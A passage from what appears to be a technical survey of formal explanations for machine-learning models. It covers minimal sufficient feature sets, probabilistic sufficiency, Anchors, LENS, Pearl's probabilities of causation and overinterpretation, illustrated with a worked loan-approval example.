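This makes verification easier, because many neurons can't change sign within a small region. It also weakens the meaning of "sufficient". In the FAME experiments on handwritten digits, each free pixel can change by at most 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A sufficient set of pixels therefore guarantees the same answer only for images that look almost identical to the original, and the network might not recognize the digit if the other pixels were blank or came from another image.

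Suppose the loan model used the amount of savings instead of yes or no, with a threshold of $10,000, and A had $15,000. If savings could vary by at most $1,000 and employment couldn't change, A would always be approved, so the empty set would be sufficient, although two features are needed when all values are allowed. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore average their results only over images whose classification can change within the region.

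The restriction matters for the bias test from the previous section. A yes/no feature such as self-employment changes by a full unit, so it can't change if *r* is less than one, and a set that leaves it out doesn't show whether the decision depends on it. An auditor would have to let protected features take all their values, even if the others can move only slightly.

A set that is sufficient over all values is also sufficient within any region, but the reverse doesn't hold. Enlarging the region can increase the size of a smallest sufficient set but never reduce it. Sizes from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both used the same region.

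### Freeing many features at once

The deletion algorithm is hard to parallelize because each question depends on the previous answers. Asking all the questions at once would give wrong results. For applicant A, freeing either employment or income alone is safe, but freeing both allows (0, 1, 0), an applicant the model rejects. An algorithm can, however, test in parallel for necessary features, which can flip the decision when changed alone, and keep them all.

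FAME frees features in batches by giving each one a cost. It first calculates an upper limit on how far each rival class could catch up with the winning class, and divides this limit into contributions from individual features. Freeing a batch is safe if, for every rival class, the contributions add up to no more than the winner's lead. (The lead here is itself a cautious estimate.)

In one of their examples, the predicted class leads class 1 by 10 and class 2 by 20. Freeing three features would use up (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of these leads, respectively. FAME starts with the feature whose largest share of any lead is smallest, which is the third, at 30% of the first lead and 15% of the second. Freeing the first feature as well brings the totals to 5 and 11, which is still safe. Freeing the second too would bring the class 1 total to 12, which exceeds the lead of 10, so that feature stays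 held.

After freeing a batch, FAME recalculates the limits over a smaller set of possible changes, which often lets it free more features. The final set is always sufficient within the region, but it may contain features that are safe to free, because the limits are conservative. For small networks, Boumazouza and colleagues remove these features with VERIX+, an exact tool from 2024 that runs a faster version of the deletion algorithm. They compared this combination with VERIX+ alone on four networks, the largest of which has about 31,000 parameters.

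| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 138 s |

Both columns contain minimal sets, so the sizes differ only because the methods reach different minimal sets. FAME led to smaller sets on three networks and larger ones on the fourth. For the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME alone took 7 seconds and produced sets averaging 322 features. The exact check took most of the remaining time and removed no features.

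The largest network in the study is ResNet-2B, which classifies small colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME's repeated search took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. It freed an average of 476 pixels, each allowed to change by at most 2/255 of the brightness scale. That leaves 548 pixels, more than half the image, in the sufficient set. Boumazouza and colleagues report a lower average of 241 freed pixels for the full procedure. The full procedure's extra steps can only free more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different images.

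ResNet-2B has roughly 100,000 parameters, nearly all of them in its last two layers. For a network this size, the method already takes half an hour to produce a set that is too large to read and may not be minimal. Widely used language models have billions of parameters, so even the smallest are about ten thousand times larger than ResNet-2B.

### A type of network that makes smallest sets easier

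Some networks have a structure that makes the search easier. A neural additive model, for example, uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. For a yes/no decision, the output is yes if the sum is at least zero. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues use this structure to find smallest sufficient subsets, again within a small region.

Let *s* be the applicant's score, and let *dᵢ* be the most that changing feature *i* can lower it. The features don't interact, so a set *S* is sufficient for a "yes" exactly when

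$\sum_{i \notin S} d_i \le s$.

Freeing features in increasing order of *dᵢ* frees as many as possible. Suppose the score is 10 and four features can lower it by at most 2, 3, 4 and 9. Freeing the first three lowers the score by at most 9, so holding the fourth alone is sufficient. A deletion algorithm that began with the fourth feature would free it and then have to keep the other three. Both subsets are minimal, but the first contains one feature and the second contains three.

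Finding the exact value of each *dᵢ* would take a lot of computation, but the method needs only their order. It narrows the range for each value until no two ranges overlap, working on all features in parallel. It then uses binary search on the ordered list to find how many features it can free, which takes about log₂ *n* queries to the full model instead of *n*. For general networks, the straightforward way to find a smallest set may require testing all 2ⁿ subsets.

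Bassan, Elboher and colleagues compared the method with the deletion algorithm on three datasets, one medical and two about credit. They ran the deletion algorithm once with the features in their listed order and once with them sorted by how sensitive the output is to each.

| Dataset | Smallest set | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
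| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

These results show how much larger a minimal set can be than the smallest sufficient set. When the deletion algorithm went through the features in their listed order, it returned sets about three to four times as large as necessary. A better order eliminated nearly all of the excess on the Credit data but hardly helped on Breast Cancer. The new method was faster on two datasets and slower on FICO HELOC.

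Replacing each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced test values cut the time on the Credit data from 133 to 5 seconds and produced smaller sets, averaging 2.7 features. But only 31% of those sets were sufficient, and on FICO HELOC only 25% were. The samples missed narrow ranges of values in which a feature's contribution drops sharply.

The additive structure restricts what such a model can learn. For example, it can't represent the loan model, where the effect of savings depends on employment. In 2023, Harzli and colleagues studied another restricted type, networks whose output never falls when an input rises. For these networks, checking whether a set is sufficient is easy because testing the most unfavourable values of the free features is enough, but finding a smallest sufficient set remains hard.

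### Networks trained to explain themselves

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), Bassan, Eliav and Gur instead train a network to output a sufficient set along with its prediction, so no search is needed afterwards. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025), Bassan, Gur and colleagues apply the idea to a network that predicts the next step in a business process, such as handling a loan application.

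During training, the network processes each input twice. On the first pass, it predicts the next step and gives every feature a score between 0 and 1. Features that score at least 0.5 form the proposed set. On the second pass, these features keep their values and the others receive random values. Training penalizes the network if its prediction changes between the passes. It also penalizes large feature scores, which pushes the network towards small sets.

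Bassan, Gur and colleagues compared the self-explaining network with Anchors, a widely used tool that searches for a sufficient set by sampling after training. On a log of loan offers from a Dutch bank, the network's sets averaged 6.2 features and took less than a thousandth of a second to produce, while those from Anchors averaged 14.3 features and took 18 seconds. They tested the sets by replacing the remaining features with random values, and 67% of the network's sets passed, compared with 9% for Anchors. Across all four logs, the network's pass rate ranged from 41% to 67%. A weaker penalty on size raised this range to 61–81% but made the sets larger on three of the logs.

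These percentages may be higher than the share of sets that would pass an exact test of sufficiency, because random values can miss the combination that changes a prediction. The approach also requires training a new network, so it can't explain one that is already in use. The new network may be less accurate. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 71.8% on the loan offers, although it rose from 66.9% to 79.9% on a log of helpdesk tickets.

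## Sufficiency and necessity as probabilities

Exact sufficient sets can need many features just to rule out the last few exceptions. Suppose a model has 101 yes/no features and approves anyone with at least 51 yeses. For an applicant with 101 yeses, no set of fewer than 51 features is sufficient, because the model would reject the applicant if all the other features were changed to no. But if fair coin tosses decide the other features, fixing 13 features at yes leads to approval in about 92% of cases, so an explanation that tolerates exceptions in one case out of ten needs only about a quarter as many features.

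Feature sets that guarantee a decision can be large, and *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) gives this as the reason for replacing the guarantee with a probability. The replacement makes explanations shorter but removes a property that the deletion algorithm depends on.

### Tolerating some exceptions

A set *S* is delta-sufficient if holding its features keeps the decision with probability at least δ:

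$\Pr(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S) \ge \delta$,

where *z* comes from the reference distribution. A set is delta-contrastive if varying its features, with all others held, flips the decision with probability at least δ:

$\Pr(f(z) \neq f(x) \mid z_{\bar S} = x_{\bar S}) \ge \delta$.

If every combination of values has some chance of occurring, δ = 1 gives the exact sufficient sets. Exact contrastive sets need only one combination that flips the decision, so they correspond to any flip probability above zero.

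For applicant A, the probability of keeping the approval is the restricted prediction from the first section. With fair coins for all three features, its values are as follows.

| Held | Probability of approval | Free to vary | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |
| 1: self-employed | 1/2 | 2, 3 | 1/2 |
| 2: high savings | 3/4 | 1, 3 | 1/4 |
| 3: high income | 3/4 | 1, 2 | 1/4 |
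| 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | none | 0 |

With δ = 0.7, either savings or income alone is enough to explain A's approval. With δ = 0.9, the explanation again needs two features.

### When an extra feature lowers the probability

Holding A's income fixed gives approval with probability 3/4, but also fixing A's self-employment lowers this to 1/2. The model approves every employee with a high income, but it approves a self-employed applicant only if their savings are high. Fixing self-employment excludes the employees, who had raised the probability of approval.

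The flip probabilities follow the same pattern. Varying savings alone leads to rejection half the time, but varying savings and employment together leads to rejection only a quarter of the time, because some applicants with low savings are now employees with a high income.

A function of feature sets is monotone if adding a feature never lowers it. Exact sufficiency is monotone, but the probability for a single decision is not. The hitting-set duality between sufficient and contrastive sets relied on monotonicity in both directions, so it doesn't carry over to probability thresholds below 1.

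The deletion algorithm has the same problem. It stops when it can't remove any single feature, which proves the result minimal for exact sets. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample for lower thresholds. Its classifier has three yes/no features and outputs 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. The input is (1, 1, 1), and δ is 5/8. Removing any one feature leaves two possible inputs, and only (1, 1, 1) gives output 1, so the probability falls to 1/2 and the algorithm keeps all three features. But with no features fixed, five of the eight inputs give output 1, so the empty set meets the threshold. The algorithm never reaches the empty set because it removes features one at a time, and every set in between falls below the threshold.

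### How hard the search becomes

To be sure that a delta-sufficient set is minimal, an algorithm may therefore have to consider removing several features at once, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Arenas and colleagues prove that even for decision trees, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal delta-sufficient set for every tree, input and threshold unless P = NP.

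Checking one set is still easy for trees, because a computer can work out its probability by summing over the tree's endpoints. Only the search among subsets is hard. In the proof, the threshold is part of the input, and Arenas and colleagues leave open whether the task stays hard for one fixed threshold, such as 0.9. They do show that finding a smallest set is hard at every fixed threshold.

Even finding an approximately smallest set is hard in general. Kozachinskiy considers two kinds of decision among *n* features. In the first, some set of at most $n^\varepsilon$ features keeps the decision with probability at least 1 − ε. In the second, no set of fewer than $n - n^\varepsilon$ features keeps it with probability even ε. With 10,000 features and ε = 1/4, the task is to distinguish a decision that some 10 features keep with probability at least 75% from one that no 9,989 features keep with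 probability even 25%. Kozachinskiy proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for all trees, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. An algorithm that reliably found sets even roughly as small as possible could distinguish the two kinds.

For more expressive models, even checking one set is a counting problem. A probabilistic check has to establish what share of the remaining combinations are exceptions, whereas an exact check can stop at the first one. Wäldchen and colleagues showed in 2021 that finding a smallest delta-sufficient set for Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT operations) belongs to a class that most researchers believe is well beyond NP.

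These worst-case results don't apply to some trees. Arenas and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for trees in which each branch shares only a few features with the rest of the tree. The loan model is an extreme case, because its tree tests every feature in exactly one place. Arenas and colleagues also show that one-at-a-time deletion works again for models in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns an approval into a rejection, if a computer can count the approvals quickly. In such a model, a held value either helps approval or hurts it, whatever else is held. The loan model doesn't qualify, since becoming self-employed can turn an applicant's approval into a rejection. For other trees, Arenas and colleagues translate the problem into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, which can still succeed on practical cases.

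### Averaging over every applicant

The difficulty comes from looking at one decision at a time. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues average the probability over all inputs:

$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,\Pr(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S)\,]$.

A set is globally delta-sufficient if this average is at least δ. For the loan model, the average is the probability that two randomly drawn applicants get the same decision, given that they share values for the features in *S*. The contrastive version averages the flip probabilities instead.

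| Set | Average sufficiency when held | Average flip probability when varied |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| 1, 2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 1, 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 2, 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

Adding employment to income now raises the value from 5/8 to 3/4. A's probability still falls by 1/4, but the probability for each of the other three applicants with a high income rises by 1/4. It goes from 3/4 to 1 for the two employees and from 1/4 to 1/2 for the rejected applicant (1, 0, 1).

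Bassan and colleagues prove that such losses never outweigh the gains. Take a group of applicants who share the values held so far, and split it by one more yes/no feature into parts that make up shares $P_1$ and $P_0$ of the group. If the approval rates in the two parts are $g_1$ and $g_0$, the group's average sufficiency rises by

$2 P_1 P_0 (g_1 - g_0)^2$,

which can't be negative. For the high-income group, the parts are equal in size and have approval rates of 1/2 and 1, so the rise is 1/8. The proof extends to features with many values and to any reference distribution, and the average flip probability is monotone too.

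When the features are independent, average sufficiency is supermodular, which means that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to any smaller set inside it. Employment adds nothing to the empty set, 1/8 to savings alone, and 1/4 to savings and income together. The average flip probability is submodular under the same condition, so a feature adds at most as much to the larger set. Employment adds 1/4, 1/8 and nothing to the same three sets, respectively.

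Correlated features can break this pattern. Bassan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the value of feature 1 and ignores feature 2, with data in which the two features usually agree. Fixing feature 2 alone raises average sufficiency by 0.08, because its value is evidence about feature 1, but fixing it adds nothing once feature 1 is fixed.

Monotonicity restores the deletion algorithm's guarantee. The other two properties let a greedy algorithm, which adds the most useful feature at each step, come close to a smallest set. The results depend on the model and the distribution.

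| Task | Averaged over inputs | For a single decision |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient set: decision tree, independent features | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Minimal sufficient or contrastive set: neural network or tree ensemble, finite dataset as distribution | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Near-smallest set of either kind: neural network or tree ensemble, fixed dataset with independent features | greedy algorithm, within a bounded factor | NP-hard to approximate within any bounded factor |

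The bound on the greedy algorithm grows only with the logarithm of the number of rows in the dataset for contrastive sets, but for sufficient sets it also depends on how much a feature's contribution varies between sets.

The computation is tractable for neural networks because it uses a finite dataset instead of the space of all inputs. The algorithm runs the network once on each row, then counts matching decisions among rows that share the held values. This avoids the verification queries that account for most of the computation in exact methods, but the guarantee applies only to the dataset. With many features and few rows, holding even a handful of features may leave no two rows with the same held values. The set then scores 1 even if the network would make different decisions for new applicants who share those values.

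A feature set with a high average can also explain an individual decision badly. Employment and income together reach 3/4 over all applicants, but for A they predict the decision no better than a coin toss. Averaging doesn't reduce the number of explanations either. An exact global sufficient set has to work for every input, and only one such set is minimal. In the loan model, it contains all three features. With δ = 3/4, however, all three pairs of features are minimal. For a majority vote over 21 features, a suitable threshold produces 352,716 minimal sets.

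### Anchors: rules with a precision threshold

People who want to explain one decision of a complex model usually settle for sampling. The best-known method is Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) presented along with a user study. It returns a rule that the input satisfies, such as "high savings and self-employed". A condition in the rule can also be a range, such as "education no higher than high school".

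Two numbers describe a rule *r*:

precision = $\Pr(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } r)$,

coverage = $\Pr(z \text{ satisfies } r)$.

If the rule fixes a set of features at the applicant's values, its precision is the probability that defines delta-sufficient sets. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) also equates the two, and treats the average precision of the rules across all inputs as global sufficiency. The rules in that average can differ from input to input, whereas Bassan and colleagues fix the same features for every input.

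For applicant A, "high savings" has precision 3/4 and coverage 1/2, and "high savings and self-employed" has precision 1 and coverage 1/4. The aim is to find the rule with the greatest coverage among those that meet the user's precision threshold. Sampling only estimates precision, so *MAnchors* (2025) requires the rule to meet the threshold with probability at least 1 minus a chosen error rate.

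The standard software simplifies this further. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of Anchors for text, the software looks for the shortest rule with a precision of at least 0.95, because coverage takes a lot of computation to measure and shorter rules tend to cover more. But a rule with two common conditions can cover more people than a rule with one rare condition.

Anchors starts from the empty rule and extends the best candidates by one condition in each round. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes this search for text, where the conditions are words. For A, the empty rule has precision 1/2. Adding savings or income raises precision to 3/4, while adding self-employment leaves it at 1/2. In the next round, the search can add either of the other conditions to savings and reach precision 1. If it had kept only income, it could still add savings, but it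 would never find the rule that combines savings with self-employment. A greedy search can easily miss a condition like self-employment, which is useful only in combination with another.

The algorithm compares candidates using samples, so it has to decide how many to draw. An earlier version, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), used Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample average is far from the true value. For example, an estimate from 461 independent draws has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the true precision by 0.05 or more. The 2018 version uses KL-LUCB, which concentrates the draws on candidates whose ranking is still uncertain.

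### LENS: precision and recall

A precise rule may account for only a few of the inputs that receive the same decision. Watson and colleagues measure this second aspect as well in their method LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency). A factor *c* is a condition that an input may or may not satisfy, and *y* is the decision. Then

sufficiency = $P(y \mid c)$ and necessity = $P(c \mid y)$.

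They compare sufficiency and necessity to the precision and recall of a classifier that predicts *y* whenever *c* holds. Precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. A factor's sufficiency is the same quantity as an anchor's precision, but Anchors has no counterpart to the necessity score.

LENS reports a list of factors and a joint necessity score, the share of inputs with decision *y* that satisfy at least one factor on the list. Applicant A's two minimal sufficient subsets give the rules "self-employed and high savings" and "high savings and high income", both with precision 1. The loan model approves four of the eight possible applicants, and each rule covers two of them. A satisfies both rules, so together the rules cover three of the four, and their joint necessity is 3/4. They miss (0, 0, 1), the employee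 with low savings and high income.

The user chooses a threshold τ for sufficiency. LENS goes through the factors in order of preference, for example from fewer conditions to more, and skips any factor that contains one it has already accepted. It estimates the sufficiency of the others from samples and accepts those that reach the threshold. Because it starts with the smallest factors and skips no others, the search works even without monotonicity. For the classifier with the misleading full set, LENS would test the empty set first if the user allowed it as a factor.

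Lowering the threshold admits more factors and usually raises joint necessity. For A, with τ = 3/4, LENS accepts "high savings" and "high income" as separate factors and skips every pair. All four approved applicants satisfy at least one of the two factors, so joint necessity rises from 3/4 to 1. But the list becomes less precise, because six of the eight possible applicants have high savings or a high income and the model approves only four of those six. The joint sufficiency of the list is therefore 2/3, below the threshold that each factor meets by itself.

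In 2021, Watson and colleagues compared LENS with Anchors on 100 inputs from the German credit data, with a threshold of 0.9. The rules from Anchors missed the threshold on 14% of inputs, while LENS never missed it. The comparison is weaker than these figures suggest. Anchors was allowed to miss 10% of the time, and a method with exactly that error rate would miss on 14 or more of 100 inputs about one time in eight. Watson and colleagues also scored Anchors by its single rule but LENS by the average sufficiency of its accepted factors, which can hide a weak factor.

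Anchors did better in a later comparison, in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), where all its explanations exceeded the default precision threshold of 0.95. PyXAI, a tool that computes sufficient reasons for tree models, almost always reached a precision of 1. The paper's own method was less precise, between 0.8 and 0.9 on most datasets for two types of tree ensemble. For one of these, LightGBM, its rules had greater coverage than those from Anchors on every dataset where it ran.

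LENS pays for its completeness in computing time, because it may have to check every subset of the features. Watson and colleagues accept this limit because they doubt that long explanations help people. To classify spam, they reduced each email to ten parts, such as the sender, the subject and the first sentence, which leaves 1,024 subsets to check. (In another test, LENS found subsets with higher sufficiency than equally many top-ranked features from SHAP, a tool based on Shapley values.)

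### Pearl's probabilities of causation

The necessity score in LENS measures how common a feature is among inputs with a given outcome, but gives little evidence of whether the feature affected that outcome. Suppose 95% of applicants have a phone number and the model ignores it. If having a phone number is unrelated to the other features, 95% of approved applicants also have one, so its necessity score is 0.95, even though removing the phone number would not change any decision.

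Judea Pearl's probabilities of causation, as Watson and colleagues present them, measure whether the change would matter. For high savings and approval, they are:

- necessity: the probability that the model would have rejected an applicant with low savings, given that the applicant has high savings and was approved;
- sufficiency: the probability that the model would have approved an applicant with high savings, given that the applicant has low savings and was rejected.

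Both probabilities compare the model's actual decision for an applicant with its decision after a change to the applicant's features. In the loan model, employment and income determine how a change in savings affects the decision. If the features are independent fair coin flips, the four combinations of employment and income are equally likely.

| Employment and income | Decision with high savings | Decision with low savings |
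|---|---|---|
| employee, low income | reject | reject |
| employee, high income | approve | approve |
| self-employed, low income | approve | reject |
| self-employed, high income | approve | reject |

With high savings, three of the four combinations lead to approval. Two of those three would lead to rejection if savings were low, so the necessity of savings is 2/3. With low savings, three combinations lead to rejection, and raising savings would reverse two of them, so sufficiency is also 2/3. The probability that savings are both necessary and sufficient is the share of all applicants who would be approved with high savings and rejected with low savings. These are exactly the self-employed, so the probability is 1/2.

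LENS gives the savings feature a score of 3/4 for both necessity and sufficiency. Its necessity score counts the employee with high savings and a high income in favour of the feature, although that employee would have been approved without high savings, and counts the employee with low savings and a high income against it. Pearl's necessity considers only approved applicants with high savings, so it leaves out the second employee and counts the first as a case where savings were not needed.

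The two notions correspond to the two versions of necessity from the first section, which are equivalent in logic but not as probabilities. In LENS, necessity is the probability of high savings among approved applicants, while Pearl's necessity is the probability of rejection if savings are low. Watson and colleagues show that Pearl's necessity is the sufficiency of the factor's absence for the opposite decision, provided the probability covers only applicants who had the factor and got the original decision. Without this restriction, the figure would be 3/4, the rejection rate among all applicants with low savings. That rate includes employees with a low income, whom the model rejects whatever their savings.

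When an applicant's whole input is known, the model's decision is certain. Lowering A's savings is certain to lead to rejection, so the necessity of savings for A is 1. This is the exact contrastive test applied to a single feature. The fraction 2/3 applies when an auditor knows only an applicant's savings and the decision.

These calculations also assume that savings can change while employment and income stay the same, but outside the model, one change may cause others. Watson and colleagues explored this with a causal model of the German credit data, in which changing one feature also alters the features that depend on it. LENS then tended to select features early in the causal order, since changing one of them could affect several others and so reverse the decision. When Watson and colleagues treated the features as independent, some of the suggested changes involved two features.

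## What stands in for the removed features

The loan model needs a value for every feature, so an auditor who wants to measure the effect of A's savings alone still has to give it values for employment and income. The calculations so far used either all possible values or fair coin flips. Other methods use a blank, values from other people's applications, or values that usually accompany the remaining features. An auditor who switches methods is asking a different question about the decision and may get a different explanation.

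### Four ways to fill the gaps

The exact definitions require trying every possible value of the removed features, which shows whether any input with the same values for the kept features would get a different decision. This needs only the model, not data, but it gives an applicant who could never exist as much weight as a common type of applicant.

A fixed replacement takes less computation, because the model runs only once. In images it can be a black pixel, and in text a blank token (a token is a word or part of a word). The result shows how the model responds to the remaining features combined with those particular replacement values, and different values can change which feature explains the decision. Suppose the loan software enters "no" in every empty field. A's income alone then leads to approval, because (0, 0, 1) is an employee with a high income, while A's savings alone give (0,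 1, 0), which the model rejects. If the empty employment field defaulted to "self-employed" instead, savings alone would lead to approval and income alone to rejection.

A third method takes the missing values from other data points, regardless of the values of the held features. It shows how the model would respond on average if other people's values replaced A's. But it can combine values that rarely occur together, such as the sky from one photograph and the sea floor from another.

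The last method draws the missing values only from inputs that share the held ones. The result is what someone who knew only the held values should expect the model to decide. The combinations stay realistic, but the held features also get credit for what they reveal about the missing ones. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* considers models whose output is the true average outcome for each input. It proves that, with conditional draws, a set of features is close to sufficient for such a model exactly when it predicts the outcome nearly as well as the whole input does, so the explanation describes the data as much as the model.

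### Applicant A when savings and income go together

Suppose half of all applicants have high savings and half have a high income, but savings and income match for nine applicants out of ten. Employment is still an independent coin flip. If we keep A's savings at "high" and draw the other values from all applicants, half the draws have a high income and the restricted prediction is 3/4, as before.

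Among applicants with high savings, however, 90% have a high income. If the draws come only from this group, the model approves all the self-employed and 90% of the employees, so the restricted prediction is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.95.

With a threshold of δ = 0.9, savings alone now explain A's approval, whereas with independent draws they don't.

Conditional draws have the opposite effect on necessity. If savings are the missing feature and their value comes from all applicants, the restricted prediction falls to the model's average output of 1/2, as before. If the value comes from self-employed applicants with a high income, 90% of whom have high savings, the restricted prediction is 0.9, so savings would count as epsilon-necessary only with an epsilon of at least 0.4.

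| Replacement values | Only savings held | Only income held | Only savings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| every possible value | approval not guaranteed | approval not guaranteed | approval not guaranteed |
| "no" in every field | reject | approve | reject |
| values from all applicants | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| values from applicants who share the held values | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses savings should draw from all applicants. Conditional draws can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, as in Bassan and colleagues' example of two correlated features. They are better for predicting a decision from an incomplete application, but they require more data, because few photographs, if any, share even a dozen exact pixel values. Researchers then need a second model to generate plausible replacements. (The same choice affects Shapley values.)

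### Sufficient fragments that people can't read

The experiments that cast doubt on small sufficient sets used fixed replacements or deleted the features. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced the "sufficient input subset", a minimal set of features that keeps the model's confidence above a threshold while every other feature takes its average value. Their algorithm masks features one at a time, always choosing the one whose masking lowers confidence least. Once it has masked everything, it restores features in reverse order until confidence reaches the threshold. In their tests, replacing features with average values changed predictions about as much as replacing them with values sampled from the data, while replacing them with zeros changed predictions more.

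Many of these subsets made sense. In one beer review, the words "grapefruit", "mango" and "pineapple" were enough for a network to predict a good rating for aroma. In DNA sequences, the subsets resembled the known binding patterns of proteins more closely than other methods' selections did.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word that mattered least to a model's confidence, for as long as its answer stayed the same. One of their models answers questions about a paragraph by picking out words from it. Given the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly picked out "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When they had cut the question down to the word "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. They left the paragraph intact, so "did" was sufficient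 only in combination with the full paragraph.

The questions in this task shrank to 2.3 words on average, as did questions about photographs. In a third task, where a model judges how one sentence relates to another, the second sentence shrank to 1.5 words. Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers 200 examples from each task. On the paragraph task, the workers' score fell from 81 out of 100 with full questions to 32 with reduced ones. On the photograph task, their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. Workers also compared each reduced text with one of the same length made by deleting words at random, and chose the reduced text only 42–62% of the time.

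Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found similar behaviour in image classifiers. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and ships. From each photograph they kept the 5% of pixels that best preserved the network's confidence, about 51 of 1,024, and set the rest to the average colour. The network ResNet18 classified 95.2% of the full photographs and 94.8% of these fragments correctly, and was slightly more confident on the fragments. On random fragments of the same size, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. Four people who looked at 100 of the selected fragments classified 19% correctly, compared with about 94% for people who see full photographs.

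On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and more classes, another network needed an average of 9% of an image's pixels to be at least 90% confident. These pixels tended to lie near the borders. In a picture of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table in the background.

### Reliance or unfamiliarity

These networks are small and old by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models. The results could mean that the networks really rely on such fragments, or that the fragments are so unlike the training data that the networks' response to them reveals little about how they handle ordinary inputs.

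Carter and colleagues favour the first interpretation. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels, and the networks classified fragments of new photographs with about 95% accuracy. The pixels therefore seem to carry real information that a network can learn, even though people can't see it.

This test has a weakness because the positions of the selected pixels may reveal the first network's prediction. The selection favours pixels that support that prediction, in the test photographs too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in text, where a method highlights a full stop for every positive prediction and a comma for every negative one. A second model could learn to infer the prediction from the punctuation alone.

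Random pixels avoid this problem because their positions carry no information. ResNet18 networks trained on random 5% fragments reached 51% accuracy on new random fragments, while those trained on full photographs reached only 10%. A few dozen pixels contain useful information, but the networks could use it only after training on such inputs.

Feng and colleagues favour the second interpretation. They argue that ordinary training never teaches a network to lower its confidence on inputs that belong to no class. When they trained their models further to be uncertain about reduced texts, the reduced questions about paragraphs grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0, and the crowd workers' score on them rose from 32 to 52. The model's accuracy on full questions barely changed, which shows that its behaviour on fragments can change a lot with little effect on its ordinary performance.

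Comparing different models gives mixed evidence. One ResNet18 network classified the fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 with different random starting values reached only 25.8% on the same fragments. Carter and colleagues conclude that the photographs contain many patterns that a network could learn. In the sentence task, however, a model with a different design made the same prediction from the reduced texts 81% of the time. That dataset has known flaws that let a model do well without using the first sentence, so both models may have learned the same shortcut. The first interpretation is more plausible for these sentences than for the photographs.

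Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make the objection about unfamiliar inputs more precise in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Earlier critics had said that when a model's confidence falls, nobody can tell whether information is missing or the input merely looks strange. Hase and colleagues see no ambiguity for a single trained model, since replacing the features is what changed its output. They object to what determines that output, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a model learns whether single words are positive or negative, and an explanation replaces the word with a blank token. The model never saw the blank in training, so its response depends largely on its random starting values and on settings its designers chose.

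Some replacements may be less unfamiliar to the model than others. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from a text: deleting them, putting in a mask token, setting their internal representation to zero, making the network ignore their positions, and filling the gaps with likely words from a language model. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and used the model's accuracy to measure how familiar the altered texts were. Accuracy was highest with mask tokens and ignored positions. With likely words, the closest of the five to conditional draws, it was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method. But accuracy is a questionable measure here, because a plausible new word can change the meaning of a sentence, and the model may then be right to change its answer.

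### Scores for highlighted words

Many explanation methods for text highlight the words that supposedly mattered, and researchers need a way to compare them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Let $m(x)$ be the model's confidence in its prediction for text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

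sufficiency = $m(x) - m(r)$,

comprehensiveness = $m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$,

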